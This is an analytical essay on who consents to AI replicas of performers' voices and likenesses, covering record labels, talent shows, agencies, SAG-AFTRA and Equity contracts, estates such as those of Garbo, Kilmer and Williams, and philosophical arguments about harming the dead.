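The evidence so far favors the labels on voice clones. Neither the 31 organizations nor the AFM identified an artist whose label had licensed a clone of her voice against her wishes, and the majors have promised to ask first. Keeping that promise is also in their interest, because they need their stars to record and promote the next album. That interest would not protect a singer the label dropped ten years ago, or one with too few fans to embarrass the label. Some label may also have licensed a clone without the artist finding out, but nobody has produced an example.

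### What musicians say when somebody asks them

The simplest test would be to ask artists about a deal and compare their answers with their label's decision. No label has published such a comparison. When Symphonic announced a training deal with the AI firm Sonilo in November 2026, neither company disclosed how many artists had joined.

Counting participants wouldn't be enough anyway, because the count depends on what a label does with silence. Suppose that of 1,000 artists, 300 would say yes to AI training, 300 would say no, and 400 would never open the letter:

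| How the label asks | Artists included | Of these, artists who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Includes only those who agree | 300 | 300 |
| Includes all who don't object | 700 | 300 |
| Includes everyone | 1,000 | 300 |

The same artists with the same opinions produce participation rates of 30, 70 or 100 percent, depending on the method. A label that used the second method could accurately announce that 70 percent of its artists were taking part. The 400 artists who never answered may not mind, or may not have understood the letter, and the label has no reason to find out.

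Individual answers could mislead even if everybody replied, because a model trained on many catalogs competes with all musicians. Suppose an AI firm pays each of the 1,000 artists 50 a year for her catalog, and each catalog it adds improves the model enough to cost every artist 0.10 a year in lost work. An artist who thinks only about her own catalog accepts, because she gains 50 and loses 0.10. If all 1,000 accept, each loses 100 a year in work and is paid only 50.

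A label with 300 of these artists would sign the deal even if it counted their losses as its own, because each catalog it licensed would bring a gain of 50 and a loss of 30. A union that represented all 1,000 would refuse, because it would count a loss of 100 against the same gain. These figures are invented too, and refusing would achieve little if the AI firm could get equally good music elsewhere. But a label could make the same choice that each of its artists would have made alone, and they might all still wish that somebody had turned the deal down.

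## Whether agencies, studios and unions choose what performers would choose

A record company answers mainly to its owners, but a talent agency is supposed to work for its client, and a union's members elect its leaders. If ties like these make an intermediary more faithful, performers should get better replica terms from agencies and unions than from companies that owe them little, especially the producers of a television talent show.

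### What an audition video gives away

To audition online for the twentieth season of *America's Got Talent*, a contestant had to accept the show's *Terms of Use* (2024). Under these terms, she keeps ownership of her audition video but gives the producer a permanent, unpaid license to use it "for any purpose whatsoever". The producer may pass that license on to anyone, distort the video, add to it, and make "animations, motion pictures and/or voice reproductions" from it.

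A second grant lets the producer, the network and their licensees use the contestant's name, voice and likeness forever in connection with the program, including in merchandise and sponsors' promotions. They don't have to pay her. The producer doesn't promise to watch the video, and she grants all these rights even if she never hears back.

The terms don't mention AI. "Voice reproductions" appears in a list that begins with composite, stunt and comic pictures, so it probably refers to comic editing, but a producer who wanted to clone a contestant's voice would still cite it. The grant of her likeness is narrower because it mostly covers uses connected with the program. It might allow a synthetic version of her in a later season, but it would be a poor basis for selling her voice to an unrelated app. She also agrees that no misuse of the video would entitle her to a court order stopping it.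 If a court enforced that clause, she could ask only for money.

The producer has a good reason to want some permanent rights. Mundy-Jackson accepts that letting a contestant on *Survivor* withdraw her permission a few years after filming could cause enormous commercial difficulties. But a company can keep selling a finished episode without the right to generate new performances. Contestants may well think a chance at fame is worth the terms, and their consent to appear on television is genuine, but it is weak evidence that they would agree to replicas, because nobody asked them about that.

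According to America's Got Talent's *Paperwork*, supporters who attend an audition must complete and sign forms, as performers do, and the show won't admit anyone who hasn't. A parent who uploads a child's audition accepts the terms for the child.

The *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026) alleges that a major studio offered child voice actors in a long-running animated series contracts that let it use AI versions of their voices throughout the franchise. The studio reportedly refused to remove the clause and told the actors to take it or leave it. The letter describes the studio but doesn't name it, so the studio's own account is missing. If the letter is accurate, parents could protect their child's voice only by giving up the child's job.

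### The athletes who couldn't say yes

In most of the cases so far, the worry is that a rights holder will approve something the person would refuse. The opposite happened in American college sport, where athletes wanted to sell endorsements and their governing body, the NCAA, wouldn't let them.

The athletes were mostly teenagers when they signed. While they were at college, their fame earned them nothing beyond their scholarships. They knew without legal advice that they weren't being paid, but they had no comparable league to join instead. Players later sued, and according to Mundy-Jackson, the NCAA claimed to own their likeness rights permanently and said it therefore could not pay former players, just as it could not pay current ones.

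The NCAA could hardly have made all the missing deals itself. Mundy-Jackson points out that there are hundreds of thousands of college athletes, each of whom might sign a separate deal with a local business. Much of the value of those deals therefore went to nobody, as it would if Ines's record company blocked the Spanish version of her album. After the NCAA relaxed its rules, the athletes' market grew quickly. The NCAA's own revenue reached a record in 2024, although a settlement with players left it with large new liabilities. Its revenue might have grown faster under the old rules, but it evidently didn't need to control every athlete's endorsements to make money.

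An exclusive right to players' likenesses could have blocked more than endorsements. Mundy-Jackson cites Rothman's warning that if the NCAA really held such a right forever, it could keep former players out of broadcasts of professional games. A rights holder with the same power over replicas could stop an athlete from licensing a replica of herself.

### Models and their agencies

A modeling agency has more reason than a talent show to care what a model wants, because it acts for her. But models often gave their agencies a power of attorney to book jobs, collect payments, deduct expenses and tell clients how they could use the models' pictures. This was convenient when a client wanted to run a photograph for another six months. The same power might also let an agency approve AI-generated pictures of a model wearing clothes she had never put on for an unfamiliar brand.

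New York's Fashion Workers Act, which took effect on June 19, 2025, separates consent to a digital replica from the agency's general powers. An agency must get a model's clear written consent before it creates or uses a replica of her, and the consent must state the scope, purpose, pay and duration of the use. The agency needs separate written consent to create or alter a replica with AI. The brand that hires the model must also get her written consent in advance, with the same details. Routine work such as color correction and minor retouching doesn't count as making a replica.

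The Act's supporters argued that agencies had wide control over models' money and images while avoiding the rules for employment agencies. The Act therefore also imposes a fiduciary duty on agencies toward the models they represent, caps their commission at 20 percent and limits contracts to three years. Requiring a model's separate consent adds protection because she can usually enforce the fiduciary duty only after she discovers a bad deal, whereas with a consent form she learns about the deal before anyone makes the replica.

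Commission aligns some of an agency's interests with those of its models. Suppose a brand offers 30,000 for a replica that would replace 25 days of a model's work at 1,500 a day, or 37,500 in bookings. At a 20 percent commission, the agency would earn 6,000 from the replica and 7,500 from the bookings, so both the agency and a model who cared only about money would turn down the replica.

The agency might choose differently if the model were about to leave, because a rival agency would then lose the commission on her later bookings. It also doesn't share her discomfort at seeing her body in a campaign she dislikes. A separate consent form protects her in both cases if she can afford to refuse, but a model who expects the brand to hire someone else if she refuses may sign it anyway.

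### What an actor in a commercial has to be asked

SAG-AFTRA mostly leaves the decision about a replica to the performer, but it decides how the producer must ask. Its 2025 commercials contract covers advertisers and agencies that negotiate through the Joint Policy Committee. The contract defines a digital replica as a program, made from a performer's voice, image or performance, that can independently generate new performances (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

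The producer must give the performer a "reasonably specific description" of how it intends to use the replica and get her clear consent in writing. It should normally make reasonable efforts to ask 48 hours ahead. If it first asks on the day of the session that will create the replica, she may refuse in good faith. The producer can then dismiss her but has to pay her for the day, so refusing the scan doesn't lose her that day's wages, though she may lose the rest of the job.

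The same consent can cover commercials the performer has not yet been hired for, but only for the same advertiser and product line and within a limited period. For example, consent to a replica in commercials for a company's coffee does not cover its cat food. Each new commercial counts as a new engagement. The producer needs the performer's explicit agreement before her replica can appear nude or in anything that could offend a reasonable person.

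The standard consent form, the Digital Replica Rider, came out some months after the contract took effect. According to Davis+Gilbert's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* (2026), the rider has separate parts for creating a replica, for using one that already exists, and for each intended commercial. The last part includes a table where the producer describes every use. The performer can ask for a copy of the finished commercial, so she can compare it with what she approved.

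Producers don't need to specifically describe effects work that resembles past practice, such as computer graphics or motion capture, even if the software now includes AI. This exception saves them from asking permission for every correction, but a performer may have trouble telling ordinary editing from a new performance.

### The 2026 film and television agreement

SAG-AFTRA's agreement with the big studios and streaming companies runs from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2030. The previous agreement, which followed the 2023 strike, already required consent for many uses of replicas. The strike showed how far the union and the studios disagreed. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said unilateral studio control over an actor's replica was "like owning a person" (quoted in Mundy-Jackson).

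Under the old agreement, a studio could use an actor's replica to dub her performance into another language without her consent. The new agreement will require her consent for films and programs that begin shooting on or after July 1, 2027, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Many actors might be glad to be heard in Spanish in their own voice. Others might prefer a local actor or object to the translation, and they may have no say until the new rule applies.

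Other clauses close loopholes that might have let a studio avoid asking the actor. A studio can now build a replica from the footage it shot for a film, without scanning the actor, but the usual protections still apply under the agreement. The agreement also limits an exception that lets studios alter a performance without new consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The actor must have received the script by the last day she performed the scene, so the studio can't rewrite it afterward and claim that she had agreed to the new version.

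A studio that sells an actor's replica generally remains responsible for protecting her. It can transfer that responsibility only if the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the same rules. These conditions partly answer the objection that a later buyer may never have dealt with the person copied. The union checks whether the buyer can pay for a violation, but the actor still has no general right to choose who holds her replica.

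The rules are different for AI training. A studio that is paid to license performances to an outside company for training a commercial AI system must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the license, including any payment. The actor has no veto, and the union can't refuse the license under this clause. The clause doesn't apply when a studio trains its own model. Actors and musicians are therefore in a similar position. Somebody has to ask before cloning them, but a company can often license their recorded work for general training without their permission.

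### When a member would say yes

A union can protect a member by making a producer ask her. It can also prevent her from accepting an offer she likes.

Under the commercials contract, a company that receives a performer's replica must acknowledge that SAG-AFTRA forbids members to let their replicas appear in work that no union agreement covers. Suppose an actor who no longer wants to travel could earn 20,000 by licensing her replica to a small nonunion advertiser. Union rules forbid the deal even though she understands it and nobody has pressured her.

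The rule has the same purpose as the ban on members doing nonunion work in person. If advertisers could use replicas outside the contract, they would have less reason to sign it, and other performers might lose wages and health coverage. In an earlier example, 1,000 artists could each gain from licensing a catalog for AI training, yet all of them ended up worse off. A union can prevent this, but only by overruling some people who would have consented.

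Pay rules can also limit a performer's choices. The 2026 film agreement sets actors' daily rate as the minimum for using a replica that an actor commissioned for herself. Unless other terms allow it, she can't offer it for less, even to help a friend's low-budget film covered by the agreement. In commercials, replicas in crowd scenes don't count toward the 45 extras covered by union terms, so a producer can't use them to fill the quota.

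The conflict is clearest during a strike. Under the 2026 agreement, studios may not use an actor's replica during a strike if the use would need her consent and she could have refused to work. A member who opposed the strike or badly needed the fee couldn't let a studio use her replica in her place. This restricts her freedom, but a strike would achieve much less if studios could keep filming with replicas of the striking actors.

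Most members who vote approve these contracts, but many members don't vote. According to SAG-AFTRA, 96.9 percent of voters accepted the 2025 commercials contracts, which it valued at $218.4 million in new earnings and benefits. The film agreement won more than 90 percent of the vote, but Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that only about 19 percent of eligible members took part, so about 17 percent of eligible members voted for it. Those who didn't vote may have been content with a deal they expected to pass, but not voting doesn't show that they liked its AI terms.

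A vote on a whole contract also can't show what members think of each clause. An actor might dislike the weak rule on AI training but vote yes for the pay and pensions. The studios wanted the agreement to last four years instead of the usual three, and the union accepted after the studios made the extra year worthwhile for members, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Four years is a long time to keep the same rules for a technology that changes this quickly, although members may reasonably have valued the money more.

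### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

In a dispute over the voice of Darth Vader, one performer's wishes differed from his union's interests. James Earl Jones had voiced the *Star Wars* villain since 1977. As he stepped back from the role, he agreed to let the filmmakers use his old recordings with voice-cloning software, and a synthetic version of his voice appeared in the 2022 series *Obi-Wan Kenobi*. He died in September 2024.

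On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added Darth Vader to its online game *Fortnite*, where he could talk with players in Jones's voice. One AI model generated the replies and another converted them to speech. Jones's family approved the project, saying he had considered the voice inseparable from the story of *Star Wars* and had wanted fans of all ages to keep hearing it.

That is a fairly good account of Jones's wishes, and his earlier agreement supports it. But his agreement to a replica that reads a script doesn't by itself settle what he would have thought of one that answers millions of strangers. Within hours, players had got the new Vader to swear, and Epic had to change the software.

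The union objected for another reason. On May 19, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles disputes between unions and employers, accusing Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions of replacing actors' work with AI without giving notice or bargaining. Other actors had imitated Jones's Vader in earlier games, and the union wanted to protect that work. It said it supported the right of members and their estates to control their replicas, and it did not accuse the family of acting against Jones's wishes.

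So even if the family chose what Jones would have chosen, the union could still have had a legitimate complaint, because permission to copy one person doesn't settle what a company owes the people who would otherwise have done the job. If the union had been able to veto the replica on their behalf, a member might have been able to carry out his own plan for his voice only if it didn't take work from other members.

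SAG-AFTRA was already on strike against several game companies, including Llama, largely over AI. That dispute ended in July 2025, when members ratified a new contract that requires consent and disclosure for replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. The contract set rules for later games, but it did not require the union to decide whether Jones would have enjoyed this one.

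### Equity's ballot and the actors' letter

British performers have had less law to rely on, since the country has no general right for people to control their image. In December 2025 their union, Equity, asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. According to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), 99.6 percent of those who answered said yes, on a turnout of 75.1 percent.

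About three-quarters of eligible members in the British ballot supported the threat to refuse scans, a much larger share than had voted for the American film agreement. But the two votes measured different things, since the British ballot was nonbinding and asked whether members would refuse scans to get better terms. Some of them may be willing to be scanned once they have those terms. The result is strong evidence that members wanted protection, but it doesn't show how many would license a replica.

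Equity then negotiated with Pact, which represents British producers. Televisual's *Actors call on Pact for AI protections* reports that members told Pact in an open letter, which had 1,472 signatures at the time, that they would reject any deal without "key protections". After the American agreement passed, Equity said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", according to Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries*.

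The deal that Equity announced in November 2026 gives members some of what they wanted. According to EconoTimes, citing The Guardian, producers would need an actor's permission for each project and would have to pay to use a replica. They also could not use a replica during a strike where its use would require consent. But Equity told members that the offer included no explicit protection against using their performances to train AI, although the union had asked for informed consent. On training, the deal seems to give British actors even less than the American duty to notify the union.

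Equity still recommended a yes vote. Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, reports that the offer would raise minimum pay by 24 percent on the biggest films and 9 percent in television over three years. Paul Fleming, the union's general secretary, called its AI terms "the best AI provisions in the business". A member who cared mainly about AI training could reasonably disagree, but she had only one vote on the pay rise, the replica rules and the missing training clause. The almost 8,000 eligible members had until November 30 to vote. For the first time, they included every featured artist and stunt performer under these agreements, so more performers could at least vote against the deal.

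On the day the ballot closed, Equity published another open letter, to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman were among those who signed it. The signatories asked the government to give everyone "rights over our personality", covering voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) notes that Equity counted more than 5,000 signatures, while The Guardian counted more than two dozen signatories. The smaller number may include only well-known names.

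The letter is mainly about malicious replicas that strangers make without permission, such as sexual videos of women and fake recordings of politicians. The union and its members have little reason to disagree about those, just as record companies and singers both want fake songs removed. It is harder to settle what a performer could do with the new right when a producer offered her a contract. If she could sell it outright, she might soon be unable to object to replicas that the buyer approved.

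### Who pays, who can leave and who can refuse

The intermediaries differ in how they earn money and in how easily the people they represent can get rid of them:

| Intermediary | Who pays it | Can the performer remove it? | Can she refuse a replica? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent show producer | Broadcasters and sponsors | No | Unclear after she accepts the terms |
| NCAA, under its old rules | Mainly broadcasters and ticket buyers | Only by leaving college sport | Not if its claim to permanent rights held |
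| New York modeling agency | The model, through commission | Yes, when the contract ends | Yes |
| Film studio, under the 2026 agreement | Audiences and streaming services | No | Usually, but not AI training |
| Performers' union | Members, through dues | Members can vote out its leaders together | Usually, but not AI training |

Where an organization's income comes from partly explains how it handles consent. Agencies and unions depend on performers for their income, and they operate under rules that require someone to ask before copying a performer. The talent show and the NCAA earned their money from other sources and claimed much broader rights. But studios aren't paid by actors either, and they have to ask actors because the actors' union made them agree to it. New York's agencies had always depended on models' commissions, yet the legislature still thought models needed a separate consent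 form.

Performers' power to remove an intermediary is also limited. A model can leave her agency, but the replica may outlast their contract. A union member can vote against her leaders and lose, and she can rarely leave the union without giving up much of her work. The vote protects the majority, so she would need a personal veto to block a deal that everyone else would accept. A union contract that requires producers to get her consent gives her both protections, which may be why the proposed NO FAKES Act makes an exception for union agreements.

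A veto is worth less to a performer if she loses the job by using it. The commercials contract entitles her to one day's pay if a producer asks for her consent too late and she refuses. It doesn't guarantee that the producer will hire her again, and under any contract it would be hard to tell whether a producer passed her over for saying no.

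## Whether estates and families choose what the dead would have chosen

If a living actor dislikes the terms her union negotiated, she can complain, which is evidence of what she wants. After she dies, others have to infer her wishes from what she wrote, said and did, and those people often collect the fee.

Who holds the rights partly determines whether the dead person's wishes count. Close relatives usually knew the person, but in the United States someone who inherits a right of publicity generally owns it and may license it without considering what the dead person would have wanted. An executor or trustee has to follow any instructions in the will or trust. A company that bought the rights may have no link to the dead person, and has to respect their wishes only as far as the sale contract requires. These groups overlap, because families often set up companies to hold the rights they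 inherit.

Wishes expressed in public are usually not legally binding. KSL's *Swedish ball-bearing ad revives Greta Garbo with US, Chinese AI* quotes the actor George Clooney, who told the Venice Film Festival in September 2026 that he hoped to avoid "being in a tampon commercial 20 years after I'm dead". Although his wish is clear, his heirs could probably still agree to such a commercial unless he puts it in a will, trust or contract.

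### Greta Garbo

On September 30, 2026, the Swedish engineering company SKF released a 99-second advertisement in which an AI-generated Greta Garbo promotes its magnetic bearings. Garbo made her last film in 1941 and died in 1990. For most of the years between, she declined interviews, dodged photographers and stayed in hotels under a false name, according to SmarterArticles' *Greta Garbo Asked to Be Let Alone* (2026).

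SKF's *Greta Garbo is back* (2026) presents the advertisement as a return for Garbo, who had appeared in a 1921 film promoting Swedish industry, including SKF, when she was a teenager working in a Stockholm department store. Photographs and film footage of her were under copyright, so SKF's team recreated her by describing her appearance in text prompts. A human actor helped with the pacing. The team trained the voice on one of her early films, which KSL reports was the only archival material SKF got permission to use. Because the team recreated her face from text, her relatives were the main people to ask about using it.

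They said yes. Craig Reisfield, her great-nephew and one of three relatives who manage her legacy, told The Guardian that he found the result touching, "having known her". The family holds the rights to her name, voice and likeness through Harriet Brown & Company, named after the alias she used when she didn't want anyone to find her.

The Guardian also asked Reisfield whether Garbo would have wanted to go on performing as an AI-enabled actor. He answered that the idea "isn't inconceivable", because she had moved from silent films to talkies and dominated the box office. *Greta Garbo Would Hate the AI Version of Her* (Donaldson, 2026) quotes this answer with derision. Being able to conceive of her agreeing doesn't show that she would have agreed. Her success with sound shows that she could adapt to a new technology when she was doing the acting herself, but it is little evidence of whether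 she would have let someone else perform as her.

Still, the critics are surer of Garbo's wishes than the evidence allows. "I want to be alone" was a line she spoke in *Grand Hotel* in 1932. In 1955 *Life* magazine reported that she had told a friend she had only asked to be "let alone". She also didn't simply walk away from films. Her estate's website says she worked on projects for another fifteen years, and SmarterArticles describes her screen tests for a film planned in 1949, which was canceled when the producer couldn't raise the money. In Embankment Films' *The truth about my great-aunt Greta Garbo*, she tells the photographer Cecil Beaton in 1948 that she had been "so stupid not to partake more".

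A relative could therefore make a reasonable argument for an AI Garbo in a serious film, a possibility Reisfield has left open. The argument for a bearings advertisement is much weaker. Garbo seems to have wanted to decide who could have access to her, and an advertisement shows her face to anyone with a screen. The script also ends with a joke on "I want to be alone", the line she had spent years disowning. The family could have asked SKF to cut that line even if they approved of everything else.

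### Val Kilmer

Val Kilmer left better evidence of what he would have chosen, because years before he died he agreed to play Father Fintan, a Catholic priest, in the historical film *As Deep as the Grave*. Pandemic delays and his throat cancer kept him from reaching the set, and he died in 2025 at 65. The producers are now creating his performance with generative AI. They released a three-minute clip in December 2026 and expect to release the film in 2027, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026).

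ISPR's *Val Kilmer resurrected by AI in new film* (2026) reports that Kilmer's children, Mercedes and Jack, approved the replica. The filmmakers say that they followed the performers' union's guidelines on consent and pay and paid his estate, and that the estate supplied material for the recreation. Following the guidelines means that the producers asked and paid someone with authority, but it doesn't show how that person decided.

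Three things suggest that Kilmer would have said yes. He had chosen this film and this part. He had also welcomed an earlier AI version of his voice, made after a tracheostomy left him hard to understand. *An AI-generated version of the late Val Kilmer is starring in a new movie* quotes him calling the chance to tell his story in a familiar voice "an incredibly special gift". His daughter told AP that he had always been optimistic about what new technology could do for storytelling.

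In *Val Kilmer Wanted to Set 'Historic Precedent' With AI* (2026), Kilmer's daughter says that he pursued the project before his death to "set precedent", so that actors could keep control of their likenesses and earn about what they would for performing in person. If he said that about this replica, his family is carrying out his decision and has little need to guess what he wanted. A signed note from him would be better evidence, since the producers paid his estate, but her account is specific and fits what he did while he was alive.

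Each piece of evidence is incomplete. Agreeing to act in a film is not the same as agreeing to let others create the performance, since an actor on set can argue about a line or ask for another take. The voice Kilmer praised let him speak his own words again. The director, Coerte Voorhees, gave Father Fintan the damaged voice Kilmer had after his tracheostomy, because the character has tuberculosis. That may be a good artistic choice, but it isn't the voice Kilmer was pleased to have back. The replica also looks younger than Kilmer did when he died (The A.V. Club, *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"*, 2026).

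The scale of the replica's role may matter too, since it is on screen for nearly an hour of the three-hour film *As deep as the grave* (Sempere, 2026). Voorhees had a practical reason to want the replica, because he told Variety that he couldn't afford to shoot again. None of this makes it likely that the actor would have refused. The actor's children could reasonably have been sure enough to say yes, even if they thought an unwanted replica much worse than a missed opportunity.

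### Robin Williams

Robin Williams, who died on August 11, 2014, made the decision himself. His trust bars anyone from exploiting his right of publicity until August 11, 2039, 25 years after his death. It gave the right to the Windfall Foundation, a charity that his lawyers had set up. The Hollywood Reporter published the terms in March 2015, after the trust document surfaced in a court dispute over his property.

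Williams may have wanted to reduce estate tax as well as protect his privacy. The US tax authorities had recently put a very high value on Michael Jackson's name and likeness and asked his estate for tax on it. A right that nobody can use for 25 years has a lower taxable value at death, and property left to a charity can be exempt. Whatever his reasons, Williams gave up a great deal. California protects a dead person's likeness for 70 years. If his would have earned a steady $10,000 a year, then at a 5 percent discount rate the full 70 years would be worth about $193,000 at his death. The 25-year ban would remove about $141,000 of that, or nearly three-quarters.

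Williams wrote these terms years before anyone could generate a convincing video of him by typing a sentence. Their age doesn't weaken them the way it weakens an old record contract that grants "all rights". It makes sense to read old permissions narrowly and old refusals broadly. If a court reads a permission too broadly, strangers may make a replica say things the person never said. For most people, that is worse than the world going without a replica for some years because a court read a refusal too broadly.

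Even so, people have to interpret a written ban. The 2023 Disney short *Once Upon a Studio* brought back the Genie from *Aladdin* with lines Williams had recorded for the original film and no synthetic voice, and the filmmakers said his estate had agreed. Playing an old recording of a character arguably falls outside a ban on exploiting the actor's identity, and it raises much less concern than a new performance would.

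Robin Williams's daughter Zelda has expressed a view of his wishes that matches his trust document. In October 2025 she asked strangers to stop sending her AI videos of her father, writing that it was "NOT what he'd want". The trust binds the foundation and anyone who needs a license from it, but it has little effect on people who make such videos at home without asking.

From August 2039 the foundation can license a replica, and the Californian right will still have 45 years left. Williams may have thought that his children would mind less after 25 years, or that a charity should eventually get some money. The terms published in 2015 don't list the uses he would have approved after the ban ends. The foundation will have to work those out, perhaps with help from relatives who will be in their fifties by then.

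### When a company buys the name

Marilyn Monroe died in 1962 and left most of her property to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg. Her will asked him to share out her clothes and personal effects "among my friends, colleagues and those to whom I am devoted", but left the matter to his discretion, and he kept a large part of them. Strasberg remarried after Monroe's death, and when he died in 1982 his widow, Anna, inherited Monroe's estate. In 1999 she sold many of the belongings at auction for more than 13 million dollars. In 2011 she sold the estate's rights to Authentic Brands Group, a company that owns and licenses brands.

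Within fifty years, control had passed from a friend to the friend's widow and then to a business. In 2024 Authentic and the AI firm Soul Machines presented Digital Marilyn, a talking replica that answers questions from the public. Monroe never had the chance to comment on chatbots, and none of the successive owners had a duty to ask what she might have said. It isn't clear that they ever held a right to her likeness. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that her estate had inherited no right of publicity, because she had lived in New York, which then recognized none after death. A company in this position relies mainly on trademarks, copyrights, and advertisers' reluctance to risk a lawsuit.

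Prince is a harder case because he did express a view. In a 1998 interview with Guitar World, he called digital duets with dead musicians "demonic". He died in 2016 without a will. Six siblings inherited his estate, and several sold their interests to the music company Primary Wave. When rumors spread in 2018 that Justin Timberlake would perform beside a Prince hologram at the Super Bowl, fans circulated the old interview. Timberlake instead sang along to film footage of Prince projected on an enormous sheet. Fans could use the interview to shame a producer, but it gave them no legal claim.

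Companies do not necessarily treat the dead worse than relatives do. A company that has paid for a name wants it to keep its value for decades, so it has a reason to refuse tacky offers that a nephew in debt might accept. It also has staff who can read a proposal carefully. But it has no reason to refuse a tasteful and lucrative replica that the dead person would have hated. If it paid 1,000,000 and its investors expect 8 percent a year, it has to make 80,000 in annual profit. A daughter who turns down the same offer gives up just as much money, but she can refuse simply because her father would have loathed the replica, without having to justify the decision to shareholders.

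Heirs who sell the rights could attach conditions, such as a list of banned uses or a veto for themselves. These conditions would usually lower the price, and the person whose wishes they protect isn't alive to insist on them.

### What people say about their own replicas

Most people leave neither a trust like Williams's nor an interview like Prince's, so the law or their family has to presume what they would have wanted. Surveys give some idea of which presumption would be right most often.

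In *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2024), the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki had participants read about a woman in her twenties who had died in a car accident, and whose friends were considering a company's offer to recreate her digitally. Some read that she had agreed to this while alive, and others that she had refused. The replica's measured acceptability was 58 percent when she had agreed and 3 percent when she had refused. Around 40 percent of respondents thought such a recreation was unacceptable even with consent. When Iwasaki asked about their own digital resurrection, 59 percent opposed it.

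The large gap between 58 and 3 suggests that hardly anyone thinks survivors may overrule a clear refusal. It is weaker evidence about Garbo's case, because she neither agreed nor refused.

The 59 percent figure is more useful for cases where the dead left no instructions. If everyone were in that position, a law that presumed consent would be wrong about 59 people in 100, while one that presumed refusal would be wrong about 41 at most, since some of the other respondents may have been undecided. Presuming refusal also leaves the task of writing instructions to the people more likely to do it. Those who want a replica have a reason to put that in writing, whereas someone who has never thought about replicas is unlikely to draft a ban on them.

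If at most 41 people in 100 would agree, and relatives guessed right 68 percent of the time, as medical proxies do, no more than about 60 percent of the permissions they gave would match the dead person's wishes. For 80 percent to match, relatives would have to guess right about 85 percent of the time.

Mourners don't seem eager for replicas either. In a YouGov poll for the British think tank Theos, published in *Love, Grief, and Hope* (2023), only 14 percent of adults agreed that they would find comfort in interacting with a digital version of a loved one who had died. This could change quickly as replicas improve and more people try them.

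Both surveys are limited as evidence of what performers would want. Iwasaki's young woman was a private individual, and Theos asked about private grief. Someone who hates the thought of a chatbot talking to her mother might not mind appearing in one more film, and actors are used to performing for strangers. A survey that asked performers about specific uses, such as finishing a film or advertising a car, would be far more useful to an estate than either.

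### Can anyone wrong the dead?

Some philosophers would say that none of this matters to Garbo, because she no longer exists. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, since death is not present while we exist, and we do not exist once it is. On this view, only someone who exists can be harmed, so SKF's advertisement can't harm Garbo, though it may annoy her admirers.

The usual first reply is that people can be harmed without feeling it. Thomas Nagel, in *Death* (1970), gives the example of a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back. He never finds out, yet most of us would say something bad has happened to him. If harm doesn't require a bad experience, then the fact that Garbo will never see the advertisement doesn't mean it can't harm her.

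But unlike the betrayed man, Garbo is dead. George Pitcher tried to solve this problem in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). He distinguishes the dead person as she is now, who is dust, from the living person she once was, and argues that only the living person can be a victim. An event after her death harms her by making it true that, while she lived, one of her interests was going to fail. Pitcher insists that this involves no backward causation. If the world blew up during the next president's term, it would already be true during this term that the current president is the second-to-last. In the same way, if Garbo in 1955 cared about never becoming a spectacle again, the events of 2026 made it true in 1955 that she would not get her wish.

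That account needs a limit, because people want many things that have little to do with their own lives. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train, learning that she is ill and hoping that she recovers. If she recovers years later, without his knowledge, it is odd to think his life has gone any better. The interests that survive death would have to be closely connected to the person's own life. What a person's face and voice appear to do is surely a good candidate, and a better one than most of the things people put in wills.

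James Stacey Taylor, in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012), denies that anyone can harm or wrong the dead, and he doesn't think our practices need the idea. Even if he is right, the living have interests to protect. Clooney, who is alive, is presumably happier if he can rely on his heirs to refuse the tampon commercial. Relatives may suffer when they see a replica, audiences may believe it, and other actors may lose the part.

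Burkett (2026) raises the issue about Kilmer in *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?* Kilmer's case shows that the theory of posthumous harm can support consent as well as refusal. If a dead man can lose when someone defeats his interests, he can also gain when someone fulfills them. On his daughter's account, a family that blocked the film would set back his interests.

The two sides agree more often than one would expect. Both can support enforcing Williams's trust. Pitcher would do it partly for Williams, and Taylor could do it for living people who want their own trusts to hold. They disagree about someone like Garbo, who left no instructions and whose relatives are delighted. If only the living have interests, her family's pleasure and SKF's sales count in favor of the advertisement, while the offense to some film lovers and the worry it may give living stars count against it. If Garbo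 as she was in 1955 also has an interest, it isn't obvious that her great-nephew's enjoyment can outweigh it.

Some duties to the dead can also be explained without metaphysics. A trustee who accepts property on certain terms makes a commitment to a living person, and breaking it later is a betrayal whether or not we call it a harm. This explains the Windfall Foundation's duty fairly well, but it doesn't establish a duty to Garbo, because nobody promised her anything.

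### *Postmortem Privacy*

Rothman's earlier case against selling one's identity rested on a person's control over themselves, which made it hard to apply after death. In *Postmortem Privacy* (2024), she and Anita Allen, a philosopher and privacy scholar, reject the common legal maxim that privacy ends with life. They want the dead person's preferences to govern, together with the interests of surviving relatives.

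For replicas, this would mostly change how a family has to justify its decision. At present, the Reisfields can answer any objection by saying that they own the rights. If Garbo's preferences governed, they would need evidence of what she wanted, and "isn't inconceivable" would not be enough. Kilmer's children could point to the role he accepted, his remarks about his AI voice, and his own plans for the project. A buyer such as Authentic would be bound by Monroe's wishes when it acquired the rights to her name, even if the sale contract never mentioned them.

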